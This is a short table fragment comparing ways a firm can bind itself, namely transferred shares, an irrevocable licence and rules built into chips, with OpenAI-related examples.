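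| Shares already transferred | Part of the firm's value | The recipient | The share register | None, since the firm no longer holds them | The firm can't reclaim them | The OpenAI Foundation's stake |
| Irrevocable licence | Permission to use something | The licensee | Whether the licensee can still use it | A failed lawsuit against the licensee | The owner can't withdraw it | OpenAI's gpt-oss models, under an open licence |
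| Rule built into chips | What the chips can run | Whoever can update the rules | That the firm has no other chips | None, since the chip blocks the act | Much, until the rule expires | None found; the technology doesn't exist yet |
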